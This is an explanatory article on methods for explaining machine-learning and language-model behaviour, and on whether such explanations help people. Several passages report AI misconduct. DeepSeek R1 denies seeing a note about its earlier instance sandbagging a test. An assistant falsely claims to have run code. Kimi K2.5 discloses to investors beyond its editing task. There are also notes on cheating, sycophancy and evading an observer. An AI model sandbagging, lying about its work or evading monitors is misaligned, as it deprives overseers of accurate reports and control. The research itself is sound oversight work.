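A follow-up paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), proposes that whoever provides an explanation should also state where it holds. In its example, a decision tree trained on German credit data refuses an applicant with no savings. The counterfactual explanation is that saving 100 Deutschmarks would change the decision. According to the explanation card, any larger amount would also work, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and housing makes no difference. However, a change of job or in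 the number of dependants might alter the decision.

A card for SHAP can expose a misleading pattern. In one example, a doctor looks at the shares that age receives for a patient and the 50 most similar patients. The shares rise with age, but raising only this patient's age lowers the predicted risk of heart disease, because the shares of other features change too. A doctor who saw only the shares might conclude the opposite. The card shows the largest and smallest effects that changing age has on any of these patients' predictions. If the two are far apart, the doctor knows not to read the pattern as the effect of age.

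*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) shows that formally guaranteed explanations of single decisions are computationally hard to find, and that in general even good approximations are hard to find. Corresponding explanations of a whole model can be computed efficiently, but they often have to mention nearly every feature.

### Using a readable model instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should avoid the problem by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she reasons that an explanation can't match a black box completely, because it would then be an interpretable model and could replace the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the recipient doesn't know when. She also shows two heat maps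 of the same photograph, one marking the evidence that it contains a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it contains a flute. The two look essentially the same, so neither explains the label.

The first argument works against approximations such as LIME but not against every explanation. "With a steady income, you would have scored 70" is exactly true of the toy model, though it leaves out most of the model. A lender with an opaque model can also make many true statements of this kind. The stronger argument for Rudin's position is that the applicant can't easily tell which true statements the lender has left out, whereas anyone can read the whole of a simple model.

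Rudin's other main claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth for data with meaningful features. She reports that COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, is no more accurate than a model with three rules about age and past crimes. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models led to larger gains because it revealed problems in the data.

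*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a proposed rule that would ban black boxes from high-stakes decisions unless the organisation using one can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Taken literally, this rule is almost impossible to satisfy, since nobody can try every interpretable model. A more workable rule would require a lender to test several good interpretable models and publish how their accuracy compares with the black box's.

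That difference varies widely. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, scoring each from 0 to 1. On one dataset, logistic regression, which is essentially a points system, scored 0.701, close to the 0.716 of XGBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees. On another, logistic regression scored only 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, but a single decision tree scored 0.932. On a third, neither simple model came close to XGBoost's 0.638, but a neural network designed to be interpretable scored 0.634. A lender that tries only one simple method may therefore wrongly conclude that it needs a black box.

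Generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, are a popular compromise. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small tables, but lose accuracy where combinations of many features matter. The toy model contains one such combination, but LIME's additive fit with equal weights, 15 + 40A + 20B + 10C, still makes the right decision for all eight kinds of applicant.

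A model can be interpretable in form but still hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that additive models with curves for pairs of features often learn shapes so irregular that nobody can check them against what experts know. On six datasets, models that restricted each pair to a simple hill-like shape were nearly as accurate as the irregular versions. Simpler models can take more computation to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer.

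Language models are a harder case, since nobody has built a good one that a person can follow step by step. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by the company Guide Labs to make part of one readable. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and a layer of named concepts just before its output, drawn from a library of over 33,000. An engineer can read off exactly how much each concept contributed to a word. The model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and the penalty for adding the concepts didn't grow as the models got larger. However, part of each prediction bypasses the named concepts, and an ordinary opaque network still determines which concepts apply, so the engineer needs other methods to find out why it selected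 a particular concept.

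## How can one find out why a language model acted as it did?

To find out whether income affected a loan model's score, one can change the income, run the model again and compare the two scores. A language model takes in text and returns text or a series of actions, such as opening files and sending emails. One can still change the input and see what happens, but must first decide what to change, what to measure and how many times to run the model.

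### Turning free text into something to measure

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) lists four obstacles to using counterfactual explanations on language models. First, a model's output can be an essay, which can't flip from no to yes as a decision can. Second, the meaning of a prompt, the text that the model receives, depends on the order and phrasing of its words, so a prompt can't be treated as a list of separate features. Third, removing part of a prompt can mean deleting it, masking it or replacing it with something milder, and these can have different effects. Fourth, language models usually generate words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs.

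Goethals and colleagues therefore pick one characteristic of the output, such as negative sentiment. They run the same prompt many times, score each output for that characteristic with a second program, called a classifier, and combine the scores, for example by averaging them. In one example, they asked GPT-2, an early language model, 100 times for a "horrible" short story about a dog. Most of the stories were negative, but some were positive. When they removed the word "horrible", the average sentiment rose above zero. The explanation is that this word made the stories negative on average, which applies to the whole set of runs but may be false of any one story.

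More exactly, let $S$ be the prompt, $E$ a set of words in it, $\bar c$ the combined score for the behaviour and $t$ a threshold. Then $E$ explains the behaviour if

$$\bar c(S) > t \quad\text{and}\quad \bar c(S \setminus E) < t$$

and no smaller part of $E$ would be enough. Here $S \setminus E$ is the prompt with those words masked. The search masks each word in turn, then tries combinations, starting with the smallest, until it has enough explanations or runs out of time. The units can also be sentences or whole documents.

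The explanation depends on which score is used. GPT-2 still wrote a good number of negative stories without "horrible" in the prompt, so that word would not explain the behaviour to someone who wanted negative stories to be very rare. If a prompt produces toxic text in 3% of runs, the average toxicity hardly matters, and a company would rather know which words to remove so that toxic text almost never appears.

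Using too few runs can also produce false explanations. In one test, Goethals and colleagues had two small models write articles from news headlines and used a classifier to identify the right-leaning ones. They ran each version of a headline ten times and accepted a word as an explanation if masking it led to fewer than five right-leaning articles. Suppose a twelve-word headline leads to a right-leaning article 60% of the time, whichever word one masks. Ten runs would still produce fewer than five such articles about one time in six, so about two of the twelve words would be wrongly accepted as explanations. If the true rate were 80%, the chance of wrongly accepting any given word would be less than 1%.

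Even a reliable finding that a word affected the output doesn't show which property of the word mattered. "Horrible" presumably affects the story through its meaning, so "dreadful" should have much the same effect. Checking this requires several edits, some that change the wording but keep the meaning, and others that change the meaning.

### Experiments on behaviour nobody planned

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated such experiments with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

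1. Sample: run the model under study on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Screen: have another language model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Investigate: have an AI agent, a model that can carry out a series of actions, run 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
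4. Verify: have an independent judge score how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum, with parameters named max and min. It multiplies a random fraction below 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for example by giving it as 2 to 9. When the investigating agent renamed the parameters a and b without changing the arithmetic, only 1 of 30 responses was wrong.

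Further edits showed that the error didn't require the words "max" and "min". The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. All these results fit the explanation that Gemma relied on names that suggest a range instead of following the arithmetic.

Other causes would have been hard to guess. A model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story remained a comedy.

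Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured results of the edits rather than treating the written explanations as established, since many of these are probably incomplete or partly wrong. For example, they measured that renaming the parameters nearly removes the error, but the claim about what Gemma relied on is still an interpretation, though a well-supported one. They also point out that the explanations describe the model's behaviour, not the internal computation or training data that led to it.

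An investigation costs roughly $1 to $2, so a developer could run thousands, but the method is best at finding causes that someone can isolate by editing one thing. When building their test set, Karvonen and colleagues removed edits that changed several things at once. They also removed cases where behaviour shifted for no apparent reason, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a small change in the prompt. Some of a language model's behaviour may therefore have no short explanation of this kind.

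### Can tools that read the network do better?

The experiments can also test other explanations. One measure of an explanation is its counterfactual simulatability, which is how much it helps an observer predict the model's output on changed inputs. If Gemma's mistake came from the parameter names, an observer who knows this should be able to predict the effect of renaming them.

Karvonen and colleagues used this idea to test three tools that read a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a small number of parts, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

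In the test, an AI agent read a transcript and estimated the chance that a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult one of the tools up to five times. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. Agents with any of the three tools predicted no better than an agent that only read the transcript. This held for two models under study and for predicting agents from three companies.

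The tools did influence the predictions. For randomNum, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as probably generating a random integer "between min and max", which helped the agent see that the names were misleading. In other cases, the tools' outputs lacked the relevant information or misled the agent. They usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

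This result has several limits. The agents could only read the activations, because changing the prompt or the activations would amount to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool could have done, since some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. The behaviours were also fairly simple, and anyone with access to the model can test them directly, whereas developers mostly use these tools where no clean test exists, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it recognised an evaluation without saying so.

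The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk for investigators to find. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves an anomalous concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt. With ordinary behaviour, the cause is often a phrase in the prompt, and the difficulty is working out which one. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence. This seems right, since the tools did no better than reading the transcript on the cases where anyone could check.

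### When several causes produce the same action

The randomNum error had one dominant cause, but a complicated action may have several. Aditya and Gerson investigated suspicious actions by models to find out their motives, which they call model forensics. An agent that puts a bug in the code that monitors it might be scheming or might have made a mistake, and the two would need different remedies.

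In one case, the researchers had Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used its product to monitor ethnic minorities. Kimi disclosed concerns of this kind to the investors in 65% of runs. It never did so when the researchers replaced the troubling content with something mundane.

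In one study, researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which mentioned ethics, the law, harm to investors and the lack of human supervision. They then edited the files and instructions to remove these reasons one at a time. The disclosure rate was 65% before the edits. It fell to 35% when they replaced the surveillance of people with surveillance of vehicles, which removed most of the ethical problem. It fell to 54% when they stated that investors faced no risk, and to 51% when they removed a sentence about the automated, rarely reviewed workflow. Ethical concerns were the largest single factor, but no single edit came close to stopping the disclosures, and it took a combination of several to bring the rate down to about 3%.

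Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden in the original files reduced disclosure only from 65% to 59%, which could have been chance. The table shows the results after the researchers removed several of the other reasons for disclosure. The remaining cue suggested that the company had misrepresented its business.

| Country | Misrepresentation cue present | Misrepresentation cue removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
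| Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Removing the cue alone had no effect on the disclosure rate, and changing the country from Myanmar alone had little effect. Making both changes removed most of the remaining disclosures. Either the cue or the Myanmar setting seems to have been enough to keep the rate up, so an investigator who only tested them separately would have dismissed both.

The toy loan model has the same problem. An applicant with a steady income, a clean payment record and a long stay at one address scores 90. A missed payment or a recent move alone lowers the score to 70, and the lender still approves the loan. Both together lower it to 50, and the lender refuses. Someone who changed only one feature at a time would conclude that neither the payment record nor the address affects the approval.

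Testing every combination solves this, but six possible causes give 64 versions of the prompt, or 1,920 runs at 30 runs each. That may be practical for one serious incident, if investigators have already identified the six causes. In practice, they have to choose which combinations to test. Once they have removed a dominant cause, it makes sense to retest the causes that seemed not to matter.

Edits can also change more than the investigator intended. When Aditya and Gerson changed the recipient of the email, Kimi's disclosure rate ranged from 88% for the company's board to 11% for its landlords, with 29% for a reporter and 23% for a regulator. They infer that Kimi disclosed mainly to protect people with money at stake, because they would expect a model acting purely on ethical objections to disclose at more similar rates across recipients. But changing the recipient also changes the email's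 purpose and usual content, so the inference is plausible rather than certain.

In another of their cases, changing who wrote a note helped narrow this kind of uncertainty. DeepSeek R1 took a maths test and found a note in which a previous instance of itself said it had made the questions too easy, to prevent an accurate assessment of models for use in autonomous weapons. In 46.9% of runs, R1 then denied having seen anything suspicious. When the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead, the rate fell to 7.4%, a much larger drop than in other models.

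R1 might have been trying to act consistently with its earlier self, or might have found a note from itself more believable. The researchers checked how often its written reasoning expressed doubt about the note and found similar rates, 12.2% and 16.6%, which counts against the second explanation. They also removed sentences about the previous instance's identity as R1 was writing its reasoning and had it write new ones, which reduced the denials to 33.0%. The results support the first explanation but leave much of the behaviour unexplained.

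### Tracing the steps inside the network

Editing a prompt shows which parts of it matter, but not how the model gets from the prompt to the answer. To study that process, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the internal steps behind a particular output. Their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

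A neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers first trained a more readable replacement for part of the network. It contains 30 million units, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers labeled units by looking at the texts that activated them. For a given prompt, they added error terms wherever the replacement differed from the real model. They then calculated how strongly the active units influenced one another and the output, discarded the weak connections, and grouped units with similar meanings by hand.

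One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The graph showed units for Dallas activating units for Texas, which combined with units for "capital" to produce the answer. It also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut at the same time.

A graph built from a replacement model may not accurately describe the original, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas units and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is also a kind of counterfactual experiment, but it changes an intermediate step rather than the prompt.

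The method can reveal steps that do not appear in the text. The model was given a pregnant patient's symptoms and asked what else to check, and it suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained units for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although it was not in the prompt. Suppressing those units changed the suggestion to decreased appetite, a sign of another condition the model had represented.

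Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and the published examples are successes. So someone who needs an explanation of one particular output can't yet rely on this method to provide it.

One reason for the failures was that the first graphs took as given the network's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph could show that the model copied the earlier "Sally", but not why its attention went to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added that explanation to the graphs. In the Sally example, the relevant parts of the network directed attention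 both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the signal for aunts' and uncles' names, the model predicted generic names for an aunt.

More recent work measures how much of a graph is readable. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 for its best method, averaged over 100 prompts. The replacement score is roughly the share of influence on the output that travels from the prompt entirely through readable units. The completeness score also gives partial credit for paths that include error terms. Neither score is comparable to the earlier figure of a quarter, because a researcher may be unable to say why the model gave its answer even when most of the graph is readable.

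Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computation can be described with about as few active neurons from its MLP layers as active features from sparse autoencoders. They trace the steps through the model's own neurons, which avoids the risk that a replacement model works differently from the original.

A trace of one prompt may not apply to the next, even for the same task. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced how three models identify which person in a sentence receives something. No single mechanism covered all the prompts, and the steps changed systematically with the sentence's structure. An attribution graph is therefore a local explanation, like a SHAP value for one applicant.

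### Asking the model for its reasons

The easiest method is to ask the model why it gave an answer or took an action. Its reply, called a self-explanation, requires no experiments or access to the network. Lindsey and colleagues compared a self-explanation with an attribution graph after Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel paths, one estimating that the sum was near 92 and the other working out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

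The model had learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another, and its explanation resembled the ones in its training data. A single example can't show how often this happens, and an explanation that is wrong about the internal steps can still help predict what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured that usefulness on a large scale in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

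They gave a model a case, such as a description of a patient, and collected its yes/no answer and its explanation. Then they asked other models to predict its answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. If Acc is the share of correct predictions, the normalised simulatability gain is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

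For example, if the explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect predictions, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Except for the moral dilemmas, which they constructed separately, the second case in each pair was a real one that differed from the first in at most two features. Every model's explanations improved accuracy, with gains ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average gain was smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and largest for diabetes, at 42.8%.

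Some of the remaining error comes from the model rather than the explanation, because a model that answers the same question differently on different runs can't be predicted perfectly. For one model with a gain of 35.6%, the researchers estimated that a predictor who always knew its most likely answer would have reached 77.8%, so a large gap remains even after allowing for this variation.

About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The smallest models did worst. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, even though its explanation implied that it would let the car continue into the women.

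These averages therefore support using self-explanations as evidence, but not relying on any single one. If a loan officer reads a hundred explanations from a good model, perhaps six or seven will be highly misleading, and the officer may not be able to tell which from the text. The tests also used yes/no questions about short descriptions, where the model had no obvious reason to hide anything, but an agent that has cheated on a task might have learned to hide things.

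It is less clear whether a model has information about itself that other models lack. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations consistently scored higher on NSG, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the family, but the other models' explanations achieved about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of why somebody might give that answer.

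### Reports that follow the wording

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested a different kind of self-report. Four leading models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error. With each action, they had to describe their state and rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could also use a tool that was described as clearing their internal state and restoring a neutral baseline, but had no effect on the task.

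After using the tool, the models rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average, with drops ranging from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A tool with a neutral description had much less effect. When Szeider varied the tool's description and its response separately, the description alone reproduced the full effect. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even when they were told to ignore such wording and report only on their progress. None of the 200 runs, including those in the follow-up experiments, succeeded at the task.

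Szeider calls this a failure of semantic invariance, because the reports changed with the wording while the situation stayed the same. The finding doesn't contradict the results of Mayne and colleagues, who studied reasons for decisions rather than reports of a state. Szeider allows that the wording may have changed something inside the models, in which case the reports were accurate. Either way, somebody supervising an agent couldn't use such a report to judge whether the task was going well.

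The funding email shows a similar weakness in stated reasons. When Aditya and Gerson required Kimi to justify its edits, its justifications included protecting investors in 100% of the runs where it disclosed, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%, but the experiments showed that ethics had the largest effect. When they made Kimi rank its motives afterwards, it put human rights first, which agreed with the experiments. The forced ranking was more useful than a list of every respectable reason, but the experiments were needed to determine which answer to believe.

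Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that self-explanations are hard to test fairly. Asking for an explanation can change the decision, as can a change as small as removing a comma. A model may also answer from general knowledge after the tester has removed the words cited in its explanation. They suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to assess. This works well for a proposed diagnosis, which a doctor can check against the evidence, but it doesn't help much in finding out why an agent deleted a file.

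### Training models to report on themselves

Standard training mostly rewards models for accuracy about the world rather than about themselves. Several groups have tried to change this by training models to give answers about themselves that match experimental results.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert a word or phrase into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. For example, a question might ask why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if adding "secretly" changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", and leave it out if the answer stays the same. They train the model by rewarding it whenever its explanation follows this rule.

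The correlation between how much a word influenced the answer and whether it appeared in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but only weakly from one kind of insertion to another, such as from random words to a user's stated opinion. In a separate experiment, models learned to predict which insertions would change their answers but still did not mention them in their explanations, so Cheah and colleagues had to train models directly to disclose these influences.

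Karvonen and colleagues used the results of CHIVE experiments to train two models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved on new cases and came close to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same transcripts. They also got better at detecting whether a hint planted in a question had changed their answer, a task absent from their training. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. Those explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong.

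In November 2026, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reported another approach, which adds a separate role, the observer, to the language model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same network as the assistant that talks to users, but its training rewards only accurate answers about the assistant. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The observer reported that the assistant hadn't run the code.

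The study compared ways of detecting problems such as lying, cheating on coding tasks and changing an answer to please the user. It measured each method by AUROC, the chance that the method gives a higher score to a random transcript with the problem than to a random one without it. Guessing gets an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Asking the observer | 0.907 |
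| Asking the assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| Having another model read the transcript | 0.828 |
| Using an activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |

Training the observer also changed the assistant. When the researchers asked the new assistant directly, it scored 0.892, almost as well as the observer. They don't know whether the assistant became better at reporting its behaviour or began behaving in ways that are easier to detect.

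This study also offers evidence on whether models have special access to themselves. Two larger models that received the same training data, but didn't share the assistant's network, scored only 0.684 and 0.647. However, they also did worse than an outside model that only read the transcripts, so their training may have gone badly, and the comparison may exaggerate the value of sharing a network. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict each other's behaviour as well as their own, and found that the models had no advantage in predicting themselves.

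The observer's score of 0.907 also comes from the probabilities it assigned to fixed answers. When it reasoned before stating a probability, it scored 0.823, about the same as a much larger outside model using the same method. The study covers one model and only yes/no questions, and one test set has just 40 items. Detecting that an assistant lied is also easier than explaining why, and nobody has tested the accuracy of the observer's free-form answers.

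*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises developers against rewarding the assistant whenever the observer finds nothing wrong, even if they have a good observer, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer instead of behaving better.

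## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be of no use to the person who reads it. "Helping" can also mean several things, and studies often measure one of them and draw conclusions about another:

- Understanding the model: researchers ask questions with known answers, such as which feature counted most.
- Trusting it: participants rate how far they would rely on it.
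- Deciding better: researchers compare how often people are right on their own, with the model's advice, and with the advice plus an explanation.
- Accepting or contesting a decision: researchers ask whether people would appeal, or check whether they can tell faulty decisions from sound ones.

One of these can improve while another gets worse. For example, someone who trusts a model more may make worse decisions with it.

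### Deciding with a model's advice

By 2020, many experiments had found that people decide more accurately when an AI system explains its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the systems in these experiments were more accurate than the people. In one, participants looking for fake hotel reviews scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the system's help, but the system alone scored 87.0%. With a gap that large, anything that persuades people to agree with the system raises their score, even if they can't tell good advice from bad.

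Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the system was about as accurate as an unaided person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the system's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the most influential words highlighted by LIME.

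On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the system scored 84%. Together they scored 89% when people saw only the system's confidence and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer, which is not a significant difference. Explanations didn't significantly improve scores on the other tasks either.

For beer reviews and test questions, explaining the AI's recommended answer made people more accurate when the recommendation was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews. If explanations lead someone to accept one more of the 42 right recommendations and one more of the 8 wrong ones, that person's score stays the same.

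On the test questions, 63% of participants found the system's help useful when it came with one type of human-written explanation, compared with 45% when it came with confidence alone, but answers were no more accurate with the explanation.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients who had respiratory failure. Their accuracy without AI was about 73%. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with a heat map over the X-ray. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not restore it, even though they highlighted bones instead of lungs.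 To notice the error, clinicians had to realise that the model was estimating age from bone density, and that this was not evidence of pneumonia.

Later medical studies have found small gains or none. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that AI advice made dermatologists more accurate, but that adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. A follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), found that explanations raised accuracy by 2.8 points. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

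*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, then with a heat map as well. Adding the heat map brought a small improvement that was not significant, and practice could account for some of it.

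| Task | Alone | With advice | With advice and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beer reviews | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Respiratory failure, accurate model | 73% | 76% | 77% |
| Melanoma, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | No significant change |
| Melanoma, 2025 | Not compared | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

The advice itself helped more than the explanation did in every row that allows the comparison. These averages can't show whether people became better at rejecting bad advice or just accepted more good advice.

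Other studies in the review measured understanding and trust, which do not show whether explanations improve diagnosis. In one, 118 non-experts preferred counterfactual images to LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction. In another, 97 clinicians rated GradCAM heat maps as trustworthy and easy to understand.

### Understanding a biased model

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, measured both understanding and trust, using a model they knew to be biased. The model recommended loans based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In a test set, it recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

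The study had 818 participants, most of them not experts in machine learning. Each saw explanations of seven loan recommendations. One explanation compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got different results. After each explanation, participants said whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed the model towards yes or no. These answers could be right or wrong, so they measured understanding. Participants also rated their trust in the model and answered questions about whether it was biased.

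In the first part of the study, 438 people each saw one of six kinds of display, including LIME, SHAP and Anchors. LIME's bar charts led to the best understanding, with an average score of 41.2, and Anchors to the worst, with 23.0. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, but the correlation was only −0.28, so differences in understanding accounted for about 8% of the variation in trust.

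Perceived bias seems to explain the link between understanding and lower trust. Each extra point of understanding went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Once Kaufman and colleagues allowed for perceived bias, understanding had no significant relationship with trust. The participants lost trust because they understood the model well enough to notice a fault, not because understanding a model in itself makes people distrust it.

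A correlation could also arise if suspicious people read more carefully. Kaufman and colleagues therefore ran three experiments in which they changed the display or the model and compared groups. The table gives the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

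| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding explicit values to a plot that only implied them | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a display that makes the same bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

Jacovi and Miller proposed testing whether trust is warranted by changing the system and seeing whether trust changes with it. The experiment with the fairer model came close to this test, and trust did follow the change. *It seems smart but it acts stupid* (2023) also found that trust depended on the model's quality. Human-like explanations had no general effect on trust but raised it for highly accurate models.

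The last row is more worrying because changing only the display raised trust by nearly half as much as making the model fairer, while people's understanding scores hardly changed. A lender could use such a display to gain unwarranted trust in its model.

The bias in this study was unusually easy to see, because sex was on the list of features. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because it listed sex and age. Bias that worked through less obvious features would probably be harder to notice. Participants also had no decisions to make, so the study doesn't show whether their distrust would have led them to reject bad advice.

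Participants' trust in the model depended more on how they expected it to treat them than on the display. They trusted it much more if they thought it would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one (d = 1.26).

### Explaining an unfavourable court ruling

In 2026, researchers at University College Dublin (UCD) and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes the experiment.

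Explanations raised cognitive trust, meaning confidence that the process was reliable, from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Affective trust, the emotional kind, rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation. Both groups given explanations still leaned towards appealing on average, with scores above the middle of the scale.

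An explanation of how the AI works is the same for every litigant, so it can't reveal a mistake in one person's ruling. Yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as an explanation of the specific recommendation, which lowered it by 0.93. Most of the effect therefore doesn't seem to require information about the case. This fits the researchers' analysis, in which feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

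Fewer appeals save litigants and courts time and money, but they also let more mistakes stand if the rulings are wrong. UCD Smurfit School reports no comparison between sound and unsound rulings, so the result can't show whether more mistakes would stand.

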